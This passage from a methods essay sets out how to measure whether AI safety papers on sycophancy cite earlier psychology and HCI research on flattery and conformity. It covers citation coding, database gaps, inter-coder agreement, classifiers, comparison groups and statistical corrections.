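- Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s count for sycophancy. Asch showed that some people will give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room has given it, much as a sycophantic model gives in to a user's mistake.
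- Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 paper on errors of judgement does not count, because it is about judgement in general. Research on theory of mind is out for the same reason.
- Experiments on how people use AI decision aids count for reliance, provided the aid is not a large language model.
- Papers that measure how persuasive a text is without studying its effect on any reader do not count.

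Research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is harder to classify. It helps explain why users like chatbots that agree with them, but it isn't about flattery or agreement between people. Relevant work also exists outside the four fields, including philosophical writing on the ethics of manipulation and the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", employees who tell their managers what the managers expect to hear. It would be odd to say that a paper citing Prendergast ignores earlier work.

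The simplest solution is to list such works separately as near misses and report two rates, one without them and one with them. If both rates are low, the result doesn't depend on how the coder classified these works. References that match a different row of the table are also near misses. For example, Lee and See on trust in automation is a near miss when a sycophancy paper cites it, but it would count in a paper on reliance.

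If the corpus is too large to read, a language model could do the initial coding. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of theories and the title and abstract of each psychology paper, and asked whether the paper involved any of the theories. A similar prompt could contain the four conditions above. A person would have to code a sample by hand to measure how often the model is wrong, then use the results to improve the prompt and correct the final rate.

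### References that databases lose

Any rule for sorting references will miss those that are absent from the data. Semantic Scholar builds many of its reference lists by extracting text from PDF files, which Kinney and colleagues call difficult and prone to error, and then looking for papers with similar titles and authors. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared a random sample of these lists with the papers themselves and found that some references were missing and others were linked to the wrong work. It gives no error rate, but papers from large conferences seemed to have fewer errors. The losses may be modest for AI papers, since a two-stage search of Semantic Scholar in *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025) found 94% of the works that a set of AI papers cited.

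AI papers mostly cite recent papers, though, while the older literature includes many books, which OpenAlex covers poorly. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, explain that the database discards any reference to a work it doesn't index, whereas the commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science keep a basic entry. They report a comparison of the same 16.8 million publications in all three databases, in which OpenAlex had 586 million references, about 19% fewer than the 725 million in Web of Science.

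OpenAlex also loses references to works that it indexes. Borrego and Urbano show an article with nine references, only five of which are in OpenAlex's record. One of the missing four is a book, apparently Lev Vygotsky's *Mind in Society*, a classic of developmental psychology that OpenAlex indexes. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found the same problem in a hand-checked sample, where 60% of the publications had incomplete reference lists. Of the missing references, 39% were to works that OpenAlex indexes and 30% were to books. Reference lists may be less complete for African publications than for most, but a count that relied on OpenAlex could easily miss citations of Jones's *Ingratiation* or *The Media Equation*.

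Combining databases doesn't help much. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) added OpenAlex's citation links to Semantic Scholar's and gained only 8.7% more links. The share of papers with no references fell from 59.1% to 56.1%.

A missing reference can only lower the measured share of papers that cite the older literature, so these errors don't cancel out in large samples. Nguyen and Eger argue that individual errors tend to cancel out, which is reasonable for their purpose of measuring the average age of references. If a database loses 19% of references at random, a paper with one relevant reference has a 19% chance of appearing to have none. With two relevant references the chance is about 4%, and with three it is under 1%. The miscounted papers are therefore mainly those that cite the older literature once, as Rehani and colleagues do with their single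 study of flattery.

Very recent papers sometimes have no reference list in the database. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that every index its team tried lags behind on recent preprints, and many sycophancy papers are preprints. A paper without a list should be left out of the calculation, because scoring it as 0 would treat a gap in the database as evidence that the paper cites no psychology. But dropping incomplete records can shrink a sample a great deal. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) began with almost 30 million records from Semantic Scholar and had just under 17 million left after removing those without an abstract or a reference list.

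Databases occasionally list references that a paper doesn't contain. Borrego and Urbano cite a study of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references the publisher had registered did not appear in the articles. OpenAlex and other databases copy these registrations. This probably affects few safety papers, but it is another reason to check the papers themselves.

A coder could feasibly go through every reference in a corpus the size of Ye and colleagues' review. Seventy papers with about 60 references each would have about 4,200 entries, which would take about 12 hours at ten seconds an entry. The databases would still be useful for looking up abstracts, although *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* found that Semantic Scholar had none for roughly 10% of the works it matched. For those, and for most of the books, the coder would have to find the work and read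 enough of it to decide.

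## Judging whether a cited work was used or only mentioned

After identifying the references to the earlier literature, the coder has to find the sentences in which each safety paper cites them. Those sentences show whether the study builds on, say, Fogg and Nass's experiment or only cites it in a list of sources for the remark that people enjoy praise.

Three levels of use are enough for this question. The table gives an example of each from an imaginary sycophancy paper. The examples draw on Fogg and Nass's main finding, that people thought better of a computer when it flattered them, even though they knew the feedback had nothing to do with how well they had done.

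| Level | What the safety paper does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passing mention | Names the work, but nothing in the argument, design or interpretation depends on it | "Flattering computers have interested researchers since Fogg and Nass." |
| 2. Correct description | Reports accurately what the work found or argued | "Fogg and Nass found that people liked a computer more when it praised them, even when they knew the praise was empty." |
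| 3. Use | Bases a hypothesis, a design choice or the reading of a result on the work | "Because Fogg and Nass found that people respond to praise they know is empty, we warned half our participants that the chatbot praises everyone, and tested whether the warning helped." |

To tell the levels apart, the coder can imagine deleting each sentence. Without the first, readers would lose nothing important. Without the second, they would lose a fact about people, and without the third, they wouldn't know why half the participants received a warning.

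Papers often cite a work several times, so the coder should read every citing sentence and record the highest level. The methods section is worth reading even when it contains no citation, because authors may cite an experiment in the introduction and later copy its design without citing it again. A paper's score is the highest level among its relevant references. Miller and colleagues' 0 to 2 score has no separate level for description, so a passing mention and a careful description both earn a 1.

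### Settling the borderline cases

Researchers have proposed many lists of reasons for citing. Duan and Tan (2026), in *Semantically Orthogonal Framework for Citation Classification*, describe an early scheme with 13 roles, one with more than 30 and one with only three. They argue that long lists multiply categories by mixing why authors cite something with what they cite (a method, a dataset, a finding). In the three-category scheme, "background" covers most citations that don't fit the other two.

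Under one of their rules, a citation justifies a design choice only if the authors commit to that choice, so saying "we could follow" an earlier study doesn't count. By the same rule, a sycophancy paper doesn't reach level 3 by suggesting that future work might warn users about flattery, as Fogg and Nass's result implies.

*MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026), a study of how well a researcher's past papers predict what they will cite next, uses a somewhat different criterion. It counts a citation as "generative" if the citing paper works within the cited theory, extends the cited method, or is motivated by the cited work, but excludes contrasts, background and tools used unchanged. On the scale above, a paper that reuses Fogg and Nass's experimental conditions unchanged would still reach level 3, since its design depends on theirs.

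Passing mentions are common in other research too. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the citations in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025, and classed 60% as mentions, 21% as support and 19% as contrast. The "mentioning" category covers background and definitions, so it probably includes many accurate descriptions. Even so, if a coder finds that most sycophancy papers cite Fogg and Nass only in passing, that does not show that safety researchers treat psychology worse than they treat machine learning.

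The scale also doesn't measure whether the authors approve of the earlier work. A team that runs an experiment to test Fogg and Nass's finding has used it, whether they doubt the finding or accept it. Approving language is also becoming a poor guide, since many researchers now write with the help of language models. Liu and colleagues hid the citing sentences from six models and had them write replacements. All six produced fewer critical citations than the human authors (11% to 17%, against 19%), and five produced more supportive ones. A supportive sentence about a 1997 experiment may therefore reveal little about whether the authors approve of it or have read it.

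Authors can also learn from a work without showing it in their text. Pandey and colleagues asked researchers which earlier works had most directly inspired their published papers. The team had the citing passages for 1,640 of the works named, and their classifier found generative use in only 7.6%. Two people reviewed 40 of the remaining cases without knowing what the researchers or the classifier had said, and found no generative use in any of them, so the classifier was not simply missing it.

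That result has caveats, since only 18% of the surveyed papers produced a reply, just over half of the cases came from the life sciences, and 4% came from computer science and mathematics. Even so, it limits what a coder can conclude from a low score. The coder can report that a paper doesn't show any use of research on flattery, but not that the research had no influence on its authors. What the paper shows is the right thing to measure for a question about acknowledgement.

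### A large test on safety and ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study, cited in the first section for its warning about rediscovery, is the closest existing attempt to measure engagement between fields. It covers 3,555 papers, 1,780 on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper in full, except for 19 whose text was unavailable, and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4.

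The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field:

1. It never addresses the other field.
2. It names or cites the other field in passing.
3. It engages with the other field's positions, or with the tension between the fields, as a major thread.
4. It makes the other field's positions, or the relationship between the two fields, its central topic.

The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it works entirely within one field, 2 if it borrows topics or techniques in passing, 3 if it argues that the fields' concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint framework that serves both.

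Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and sorted the papers into four groups. They called papers that scored low on both scales "disengaged", and 95.4% of the papers fell into this group. Of the other 163 papers, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion of the other field, 59 engage with the other field and connect its concerns to their own, and 32 engage with the other field mainly to attack it.

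The model also recorded whether each paper referred to the other field. Among safety papers, 60% never refer to ethics, and another 34% refer to it but count as disengaged. For ethics papers, the figures are 75% and 21%. In both fields, more than four in five of the papers that refer to the other field only mention it. One example given of a passing reference is a safety paper's remark that safety and social discrimination problems in language models are usually explicit and well recognised.

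About 40% of safety papers refer to ethics, but only 44 of them (about 2.5% of all safety papers) score 3 or 4 for engagement. Counting references instead of engagement therefore gives a figure about 16 times as high.

None of this measures whether safety researchers use psychology or HCI, and the engagement scale wouldn't transfer well to that question. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instructed the model to give a safety paper that covers an ethics topic, such as fairness or privacy, a 1 for engagement unless it addresses ethics as a field. That makes sense in a study of two communities that argue with each other. But a sycophancy paper that based its whole experiment on Fogg and Nass without discussing HCI as a field would also score 1 and probably count as disengaged, even though it would reach level 3 on the scale of use.

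### How far two coders agree

Judgements about whether a cited work was used or only mentioned are unreliable if another reader would make different ones, so researchers have at least two coders classify the same citations and report how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two coders who both label most citations as passing mentions will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

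Suppose that two people each read the same 100 citations and decide whether each is a passing mention or something more:

| | Coder B: passing mention | Coder B: something more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: passing mention | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Coder A: something more | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 15 = 85 citations, or 85%. To estimate how much of that is luck, kappa uses the totals. Coder A chose "passing mention" 80% of the time and Coder B 75%, so if they had chosen at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen it for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the citations. They would both have chosen "something more" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and kappa is the share of the remaining 35 points that the coders achieved:

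κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

If Coder B had lazily labeled all 100 citations passing mentions, the two coders would still have agreed on 80 of them. But chance agreement would also have been 80%, so kappa would have been 0.

By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. A weighted version is better for the three-level scale because it penalises a disagreement between 1 and 3 more than one between 2 and 3.

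Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked their language model in this way. They scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged group. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Wherever their score differed from the model's, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they thought the reasons justified it. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

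Agreement figures calculated after one coder has read the other's reasons are weaker evidence than they look. In the worked example, the coders disagree on 15 citations. Suppose Coder A reads Coder B's reasons and switches to B's answer on eight of them, five from the cell with 10 and three from the cell with 5. Agreement rises to 93% and kappa to 0.81, even if Coder A was right the first time on all eight. Some changes will be improvements, since a model can find a sentence that a tired reader missed. Others will happen because the reasons sound good, and the final kappa doesn't distinguish between the two.

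Caution is especially important when the other coder is a machine, because a model's explanations can make people rely more on its wrong answers, as the first section noted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later describe their check as independent human verification and quote the final figures, but the first pair, 0.48 and 0.38, is closer to an independent test.

Their main result probably holds anyway. The most damaging error would be many engaged papers among the roughly 3,360 that the model first classified as disengaged. If they had found no such paper in their random sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or around 100 papers. Adding those to the 163 would lower the disengaged share to about 93%. A count of flattery research in 70 sycophancy papers would have much less room for error, because a few changed scores could move the result by several percentage points.

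It is better for coders to work separately until both have finished. Pandey and colleagues had two people label the same 300 citing passages without seeing the classifier's answers. Kappa was 0.78 for whether a citation was generative and 0.72 for which of the six roles it played, so people can agree well on these judgements. Agreement between people and a model can be lower. Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 between their model and the majority of three human annotators.

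The 2025 paper *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* reports that annotators disagreed over whether a citation supported or disputed the cited work, and were then shown predictions from GPT and Gemini before they made the final decision. This may well have made the labels more consistent, but because the annotators had seen model predictions, any later agreement between their labels and a language model would be very weak evidence that the model classifies citations correctly.

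Coders who disagree have to settle on a final score, and discussing the difficult cases is a good way to do it. They should calculate kappa before the discussion and report that value.

### Citations that misreport the work

A paper can describe earlier research at length and get it wrong. Jiang and colleagues, whose count of psychology citations appeared in the previous section, also examined how papers on language models use research on theory of mind. They describe four common problems. An invented sycophancy paper could make the same mistakes:

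- Authors stretch a concept too far. Some papers treat two classic tests of theory of mind as equivalent, although one asks what a person wrongly believes about the world and the other asks what one person believes about another person's belief. A sycophancy paper would do something similar if it cited Asch's conformity experiments to show that people enjoy flattery. Nobody flattered Asch's participants.
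- Authors cite the famous studies and overlook better ones. Papers tend to cite a 1978 article on chimpanzees and a 1985 study of autistic children, when a 2004 study of how children's abilities develop in stages would suit work on how a model's abilities change during training. A paper on chatbots that abandon correct answers might likewise cite Jones's *Ingratiation* when Asch is closer to its subject.
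- Authors misread findings or drop the caveats. Some cite research on brain activity to support claims about social behaviour. Others cite studies of children's gaze as evidence of an unconscious theory of mind without mentioning that psychologists dispute this reading. The equivalent would be to cite Fogg and Nass as proof that people always fall for flattery, and not mention that the experiment had 41 participants.
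- Authors rely on summaries by other AI researchers. If the first paper to bring a psychological study into the field misunderstood it, later papers repeat the mistake. A sycophancy paper could do this by citing a 2024 machine-learning paper for the claim that flattery works on people.

This is a case study, so it gives no rate of misuse. It names the psychology papers in its examples but mostly refers to "some" papers on language models, which makes its judgements hard to check. The second problem is often a matter of taste, since citing a famous study accurately is not an error. The other three are more serious, and a count of references would miss all of them.

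If a paper takes its ideas about flattery from another AI paper and doesn't cite the older work, it looks the same in the count as a paper written without any knowledge of the subject. The coder can note such second-hand citations but shouldn't credit them as direct ones.

Misreports need their own column next to the three levels. An inaccurate description can't score 2, and scoring it as a passing mention would hide the error. A study design based on a misread finding is worse still, yet without the extra column it would score 3. To spot these cases, the coder has to compare the safety paper's sentence with at least the abstract of the cited work, and sometimes with its results.

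### What automatic classifiers can do

Programs that predict the purpose of a citation from the surrounding text have existed for about 20 years. Researchers usually test them on citations that people have labelled by hand. One such collection, ACL-ARC, holds nearly 2,000 citations from language-processing papers in six categories: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. SciCite is much larger but has only three categories, for background, method and comparison of results.

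The standard measure of accuracy is F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro F1 averages the score across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. On ACL-ARC, *Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification* (Vodička, Šmíd and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 73.3% for its best model and describes this as a significant improvement on earlier results. On SciCite, the best system on HyperAI's public leaderboard, *Citation Intent Classification On Scicite*, scores 89.5%. The difference is probably due in large part to SciCite having half as many categories.

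Vodička and colleagues tested small models that are well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026. Stronger models may do better, but the human labels limit how well any model can do, because people disagree about how to classify a fair number of citations.

Classifiers also lose accuracy outside the field of their training data. Duan and Tan report that performance falls dramatically when models that work on ACL-ARC are applied to ACT2, a multidisciplinary collection with nearly the same categories. *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) also describes ACT2, which includes psychology, as challenging for existing methods. Sycophancy papers come from several disciplines too, so classifiers are likely to have similar trouble with them.

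The classifier that Pandey and colleagues built comes closest to separating use from mention. On about 1,200 passages that people had labelled, it found 93% of the generative citations, but only 63% of the passages it called generative really were. It therefore reported almost 50% more generative citations than the human coders did. The researchers had deliberately included a large share of generative citations in their sample. These are rarer in ordinary text, so false alarms make up more of the total there and the excess is probably greater. Relying on this classifier would overstate how much safety papers use psychology.

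These programs read only the citing passage, so none of them checks whether it describes the cited work correctly. To check this, a coder could give a current general-purpose model the three levels, the citing sentences and the cited work's abstract, then compare the model's scores with blind human scores.

A small corpus doesn't need any of this. If each of 70 papers cites three relevant older works twice each, every coder has 420 sentences to read, which takes about seven hours at a minute a sentence. In a corpus of thousands of papers, it would make sense to run several models and have people read the sentences where the models disagree. Those sentences are likely to be hard for people too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time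 on texts the models disagreed on.

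## Setting a fair comparison and stating the uncertainty

Suppose a coder reads 70 AI safety papers on sycophancy and finds that 20 (29%) cite earlier research on flattery or conformity. These figures are invented, but a real count would produce something similar. Whether 29% is low depends on how often comparable papers cite the same research. If 75% of HCI papers on flattering chatbots cite it, the safety papers are well behind, but if 30% do, the two groups are about level. The comparison also has to allow for chance, since a different 70 papers would give a somewhat different figure, and for mistakes in classifying the papers.

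Nobody appears to have published an expected rate for papers on sycophancy, manipulation or reliance. The closest evidence is from studies of citation habits in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and in neighbouring fields. Most of their data end in 2022 or 2023, when the first papers in Ye and colleagues' review were just appearing, so they describe the habits safety researchers inherited more than their current ones.

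### How widely language researchers cite

Wahle and colleagues (2023) found that 2.6% of NLP citations go to psychology. To judge whether that share is low, they averaged the shares that 23 fields give to psychology. NLP was 5 percentage points below the average, which must therefore be about 7.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to NLP because the average includes psychology's citations to itself. If half of psychology's citations went to psychology, that alone would add about 2 points to the average (50 ÷ 23), so excluding those citations would shrink the gap but probably not close it.

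Most NLP citations go to computer science, whose share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. To express this kind of narrowing as a single number, Wahle and colleagues proposed a field diversity index:

D = 1 − Σ p<sub>f</sub>²

p<sub>f</sub> is the share of citations that go to field f, and the sum covers all fields. D is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is 0 when every citation goes to one field and approaches 1 when citations spread evenly over many fields.

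Take a paper with ten references, of which eight are to computer science, one is to linguistics and one is to psychology:

D = 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34

Replacing the linguistics reference with a second one from psychology lowers D to 0.32, although the paper now cites more psychology. Similarly, citations in NLP as a whole became less diverse, but psychology's share of the citations that went outside computer science rose. A fall in D is therefore not evidence that a field is losing interest in psychology.

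The study's main result is that the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, however, the 0.31 is for citations that NLP papers receive. For citations that NLP papers make, Wahle and colleagues report a fall of 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. They give an overall value of 0.57 for those citations, but the shares they publish (81.8% to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics and 2.6% to psychology) give an index of about 0.32. Perhaps they split computer science into subfields in their calculation. NLP has clearly become narrower, but these values are too uncertain to use as a benchmark for safety papers.

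### Why reference lists are getting younger

Much of the research on flattery and automation is decades old, so a general reluctance to cite old work would lower the expected rate. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined citations in about 71,500 NLP papers. About 62% of the works cited had appeared in the five years before the citing paper, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of references at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues call the failure to cite enough good older work "citational amnesia", but acknowledge that they can't measure it directly because an expert would have to judge which older works were good and relevant.

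The fall is smaller in absolute numbers because reference lists grew by 42% over the same seven years. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have had about six old ones, while its 2021 equivalent would have had 28 references, about five of them old. The share of old references fell mainly because authors cited more recent work.

Nguyen and Eger studied about 300,000 preprints in 15 subfields from 2013 to 2022 and found that papers throughout AI cite more recent work. The table shows the average age of the works cited by papers in seven of the subfields.

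| Subfield | Papers in 2013 | Papers in 2022 | Average age of cited works in 2013 (years) | Average age in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 219 | 7,133 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 662 | 14,625 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 696 | 13,754 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 1,383 | 2,114 | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Cryptography and security | 460 | 2,843 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Algorithms | 704 | 1,237 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
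| Particle physics | 4,642 | 5,174 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Nguyen and Eger think that fast growth explains the change and that NLP researchers have no special bias against old work. When a field publishes far more each year, most of the papers available to cite are recent. They also point out that the average age of cited papers barely moved between 2020 and 2022, so the fall may be nearly over.

A rough calculation shows that a growing field can have young reference lists without any prejudice against old papers. The main NLP conference received 664 submissions in 2013 and 3,378 in 2022, about five times as many. If the field had always grown at that rate, only about 17% of its papers would be more than ten years old (5<sup>−10/9</sup> ≈ 0.17). Authors who picked their references at random would then cite about 17% old work, almost exactly the share Singh and colleagues measured for 2021. The match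 is partly luck, since nobody cites at random and growth was not steady.

The general AI row fits this explanation less well. The 2013 figures look unusual, so 2014 is a better starting point. From 2014 to 2022, the number of general AI papers tripled and the average age of their references fell by 41%. The number of machine-learning papers grew nearly 19-fold over the same period, yet the average age of their references fell by only 24%. General AI papers may be citing work from faster-growing neighbouring categories. If so, growth in a paper's own category is a poor guide to the range of papers its authors could cite.

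Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) dispute the growth explanation in *Citation Amnesia*. They used OpenAlex data on 20 fields from 1980 to 2023 and found that citations to older work had recently declined in many fields, including psychology from about 2020. NLP had the steepest fall, 12.8% from its peak. To allow for growth, they divided the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers. The fall in NLP was still 10.4%, and they concluded that growth was not directly driving it.

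However, this adjustment can't remove the effect of growth. If a field doubles from 50,000 papers to 100,000 and the average age of its references stays the same, the adjusted age still falls by 6%. Dividing by a growing number makes any decline look bigger, so a smaller adjusted decline should mean that the number of papers shrank. The 2024 paper also reports that the average age of references in NLP tended to fall as the number of papers rose from 2010 to 2020 (a correlation of −0.47), as Nguyen and Eger would predict. Growth seems the better explanation for most of the change in AI, although neither team has tested it properly.

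Growth can explain why old works make up a smaller share of the reference list. It is a weaker explanation for citing none, because a single old study adds only one reference. Papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 55 references in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

More recent studies don't change these findings much. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, also used data that end in 2022. For papers published from 2018 to 2022, they found that the average reference was 4.79 years old in industry-funded work and 5.03 years old in unfunded work. This difference of about three months is too small to matter here.

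Trends after 2022 will be harder to interpret because language models may change which works authors cite. In the test by Liu and colleagues, for citations that criticise or contrast, four of the six models chose works that were significantly older than those the human authors had chosen, by 1.6 to 3.1 years on average. If the average age of cited works starts to rise again, language models may be responsible rather than new interest in old research.

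### Choosing comparison groups

One way to set an expected rate is to calculate how often papers in one field would cite another if authors chose at random from everything available. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, did this for NLP, machine learning and computer vision, with papers published up to 2024. For example, if machine-learning papers make up 30% of the pool and receive 30% of the citations from vision papers, the ratio of observed to expected citations is 1. In 2022–2024, papers in each field cited their own field at about twice the expected rate (1.99 to 2.26). Vision papers cited machine learning slightly more than expected (1.12), while vision and NLP papers cited each other far less than expected (0.06 in one direction and 0.11 in the other).

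Random choice is a poor standard for judging what safety papers cite. OpenAlex lists about 25 million psychology papers, nearly all irrelevant to sycophancy, so any reasonable paper on the subject would have an expected citation rate close to zero. A better expected rate comes from papers whose authors had a similar reason to cite older research, and three groups of these would be useful.

Other papers on language models can show whether a low rate is peculiar to safety research. A better comparison would use papers on other behaviours that psychologists studied first, such as overconfidence or framing (the way wording changes people's choices). The 25% of all language-model papers that cite some psychology is an unsuitable benchmark because it includes papers on topics such as faster chips, which have no reason to cite research on flattery. The coder would write a topic rule for each behaviour,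 like the one for sycophancy, and count in the same way. If 29% of sycophancy papers and 30% of framing papers cite their older literatures, any neglect is common to language-model research in general.

HCI papers on the same behaviour show how often researchers cite the older literature when they know it. Even for these papers, the expected rate is below 100%. In Benk and colleagues' count, only about a quarter of articles measuring trust in AI cite Lee and See, the most cited work. The share that cites at least one earlier study must be higher, but their count doesn't include it. The coder should also match the groups by type of study. HCI papers usually involve human participants and many safety papers don't, so a raw comparison would partly measure that difference.

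Counting citations in the reverse direction shows whether the neglect is mutual. Fogg and Nass couldn't cite a 2024 safety paper, so the count has to use recent work, such as psychology and HCI papers since 2024 on chatbots that flatter. If few of them cite safety research on sycophancy, the two groups are overlooking each other, and blaming only the safety researchers would be misleading.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) is an example of how to count citations between two fields in both directions. The fields do much the same job, since reward models score a language model's answers during training and evaluation metrics score answers to measure their quality. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by words in the title or abstract, such as "metric" or "reward". Citations between the fields were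 less than 10% of the total. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own field, compared with 15–20% in metrics papers. The keywords are crude, since they also include "policy", and Gehrmann doesn't estimate how many cross-citations to expect from the sizes of the fields. But the count runs to 2025, and it shows that the two fields didn't cite each other much.

The groups should have reference lists of similar length. Suppose that each reference had a 1 in 200 chance of being about flattery. A paper with 20 references would have about a 10% chance of citing at least one such work, and a paper with 55 references about a 24% chance. If the lists differ a lot in length, the coder can also report relevant works per 100 references.

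The same person should also count every group with the same rules and data, because borrowing a rate from another study is risky. Singh and colleagues put the share of NLP references at least ten years old at about 17.5% in 2021. Nguyen and Eger used the same definition and also took their reference lists from Semantic Scholar, but they put the share at 3.7%. They studied preprints instead of conference and journal papers, though that seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

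### How much chance can move the rate

A 95% confidence interval gives a range that allows for chance. If someone drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a share of papers, the Wilson interval works well even with small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of papers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 of 70 papers:

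(0.286 + 0.027 ± 0.109) / 1.055 = 0.19 to 0.40

The true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 40%, so it may be above or below a third. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives a similar range here but is unreliable near zero. If none of the 70 papers cited the older research, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 5%.

When comparing two groups, the coder should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because the groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the groups differ. Suppose that 35 of 70 HCI papers (50%) cite the earlier research. Their interval is 39% to 61%, which slightly overlaps the safety papers' 19% to 40%. The difference is 21 points, and its 95% interval is about 5 to 36 points (by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals). The HCI papers do cite the research more often, but the gap could be small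 or very large.

These intervals assume that the papers are independent random draws from a larger set. The 70 papers in Ye and colleagues' review were not drawn that way, and an interval can't correct for what their search missed. The intervals will also be too narrow if a few teams wrote many of the papers, because a team often reuses its reference list. One remedy for this is to draw whole teams at random, with replacement, recalculate the rate thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

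### Correcting for coding mistakes

Coders sometimes miss a relevant citation or count an irrelevant one, and both mistakes are more likely when the coder is a program or language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers who use a language model as a judge typically publish the raw rate without a confidence interval, and that this rate is generally biased.

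If people have checked a sample by hand, they can correct the rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In plain terms:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of qualifying papers that the coder catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other papers that the coder wrongly flags. Suppose that a program catches 80% of the papers that cite earlier research on flattery, wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and reports a rate of 15%:

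(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.07

The true rate is about 7%, less than half the reported one. Out of 1,000 papers, 71 would cite the research. The program would correctly flag 57 of those and wrongly flag 93 of the other 929, for a total of 150 flagged papers, most of which don't cite the research.

False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme example from online platforms. When only 0.1% of posts break the rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half the flagged posts don't break the rules.

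The correction can also raise a rate. A careful person reading reference lists will rarely flag an irrelevant paper but may overlook a few relevant ones. With a detection rate of 80% and no false alarms, an observed rate of 15% is corrected to 19%.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose that the 10% false-alarm rate came from 50 papers checked by hand, five of which the program had wrongly flagged. The Wilson interval for that rate is 4% to 21%. A false-alarm rate of 4% would give a corrected rate of about 14%, while anything above 15% would give a negative result, which would count as zero. The corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 14%, even before allowing for chance in which papers the corpus contains. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detection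 and false-alarm rates are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a good example of including this uncertainty. It used a classifier to judge whether comments by two different reviewers were similar. On a hand-labelled set, the classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others (97%). The researchers then redrew their 82 papers at random 10,000 times, randomly varied the two error rates each time, applied the correction, and took the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure would work for a count of citations.

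The study also notes that the correction assumes the same error rates throughout the data. That is doubtful when comparing safety papers with HCI papers. An HCI paper is more likely to name a theory that a program can recognise, such as computers as social actors, while a safety paper might cite the same research under a vague description. The program would then detect a larger share of the HCI citations and exaggerate the gap, so the coder should hand-check a sample from each group and correct each group's citation rate separately.

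## A worked count on well-known papers

The steps above are easier to judge when applied to real reference lists. This new count covers five papers on sycophancy with 232 references in total. Four are fairly well known among researchers on the subject, and the fifth is included for contrast because it discusses ingratiation.

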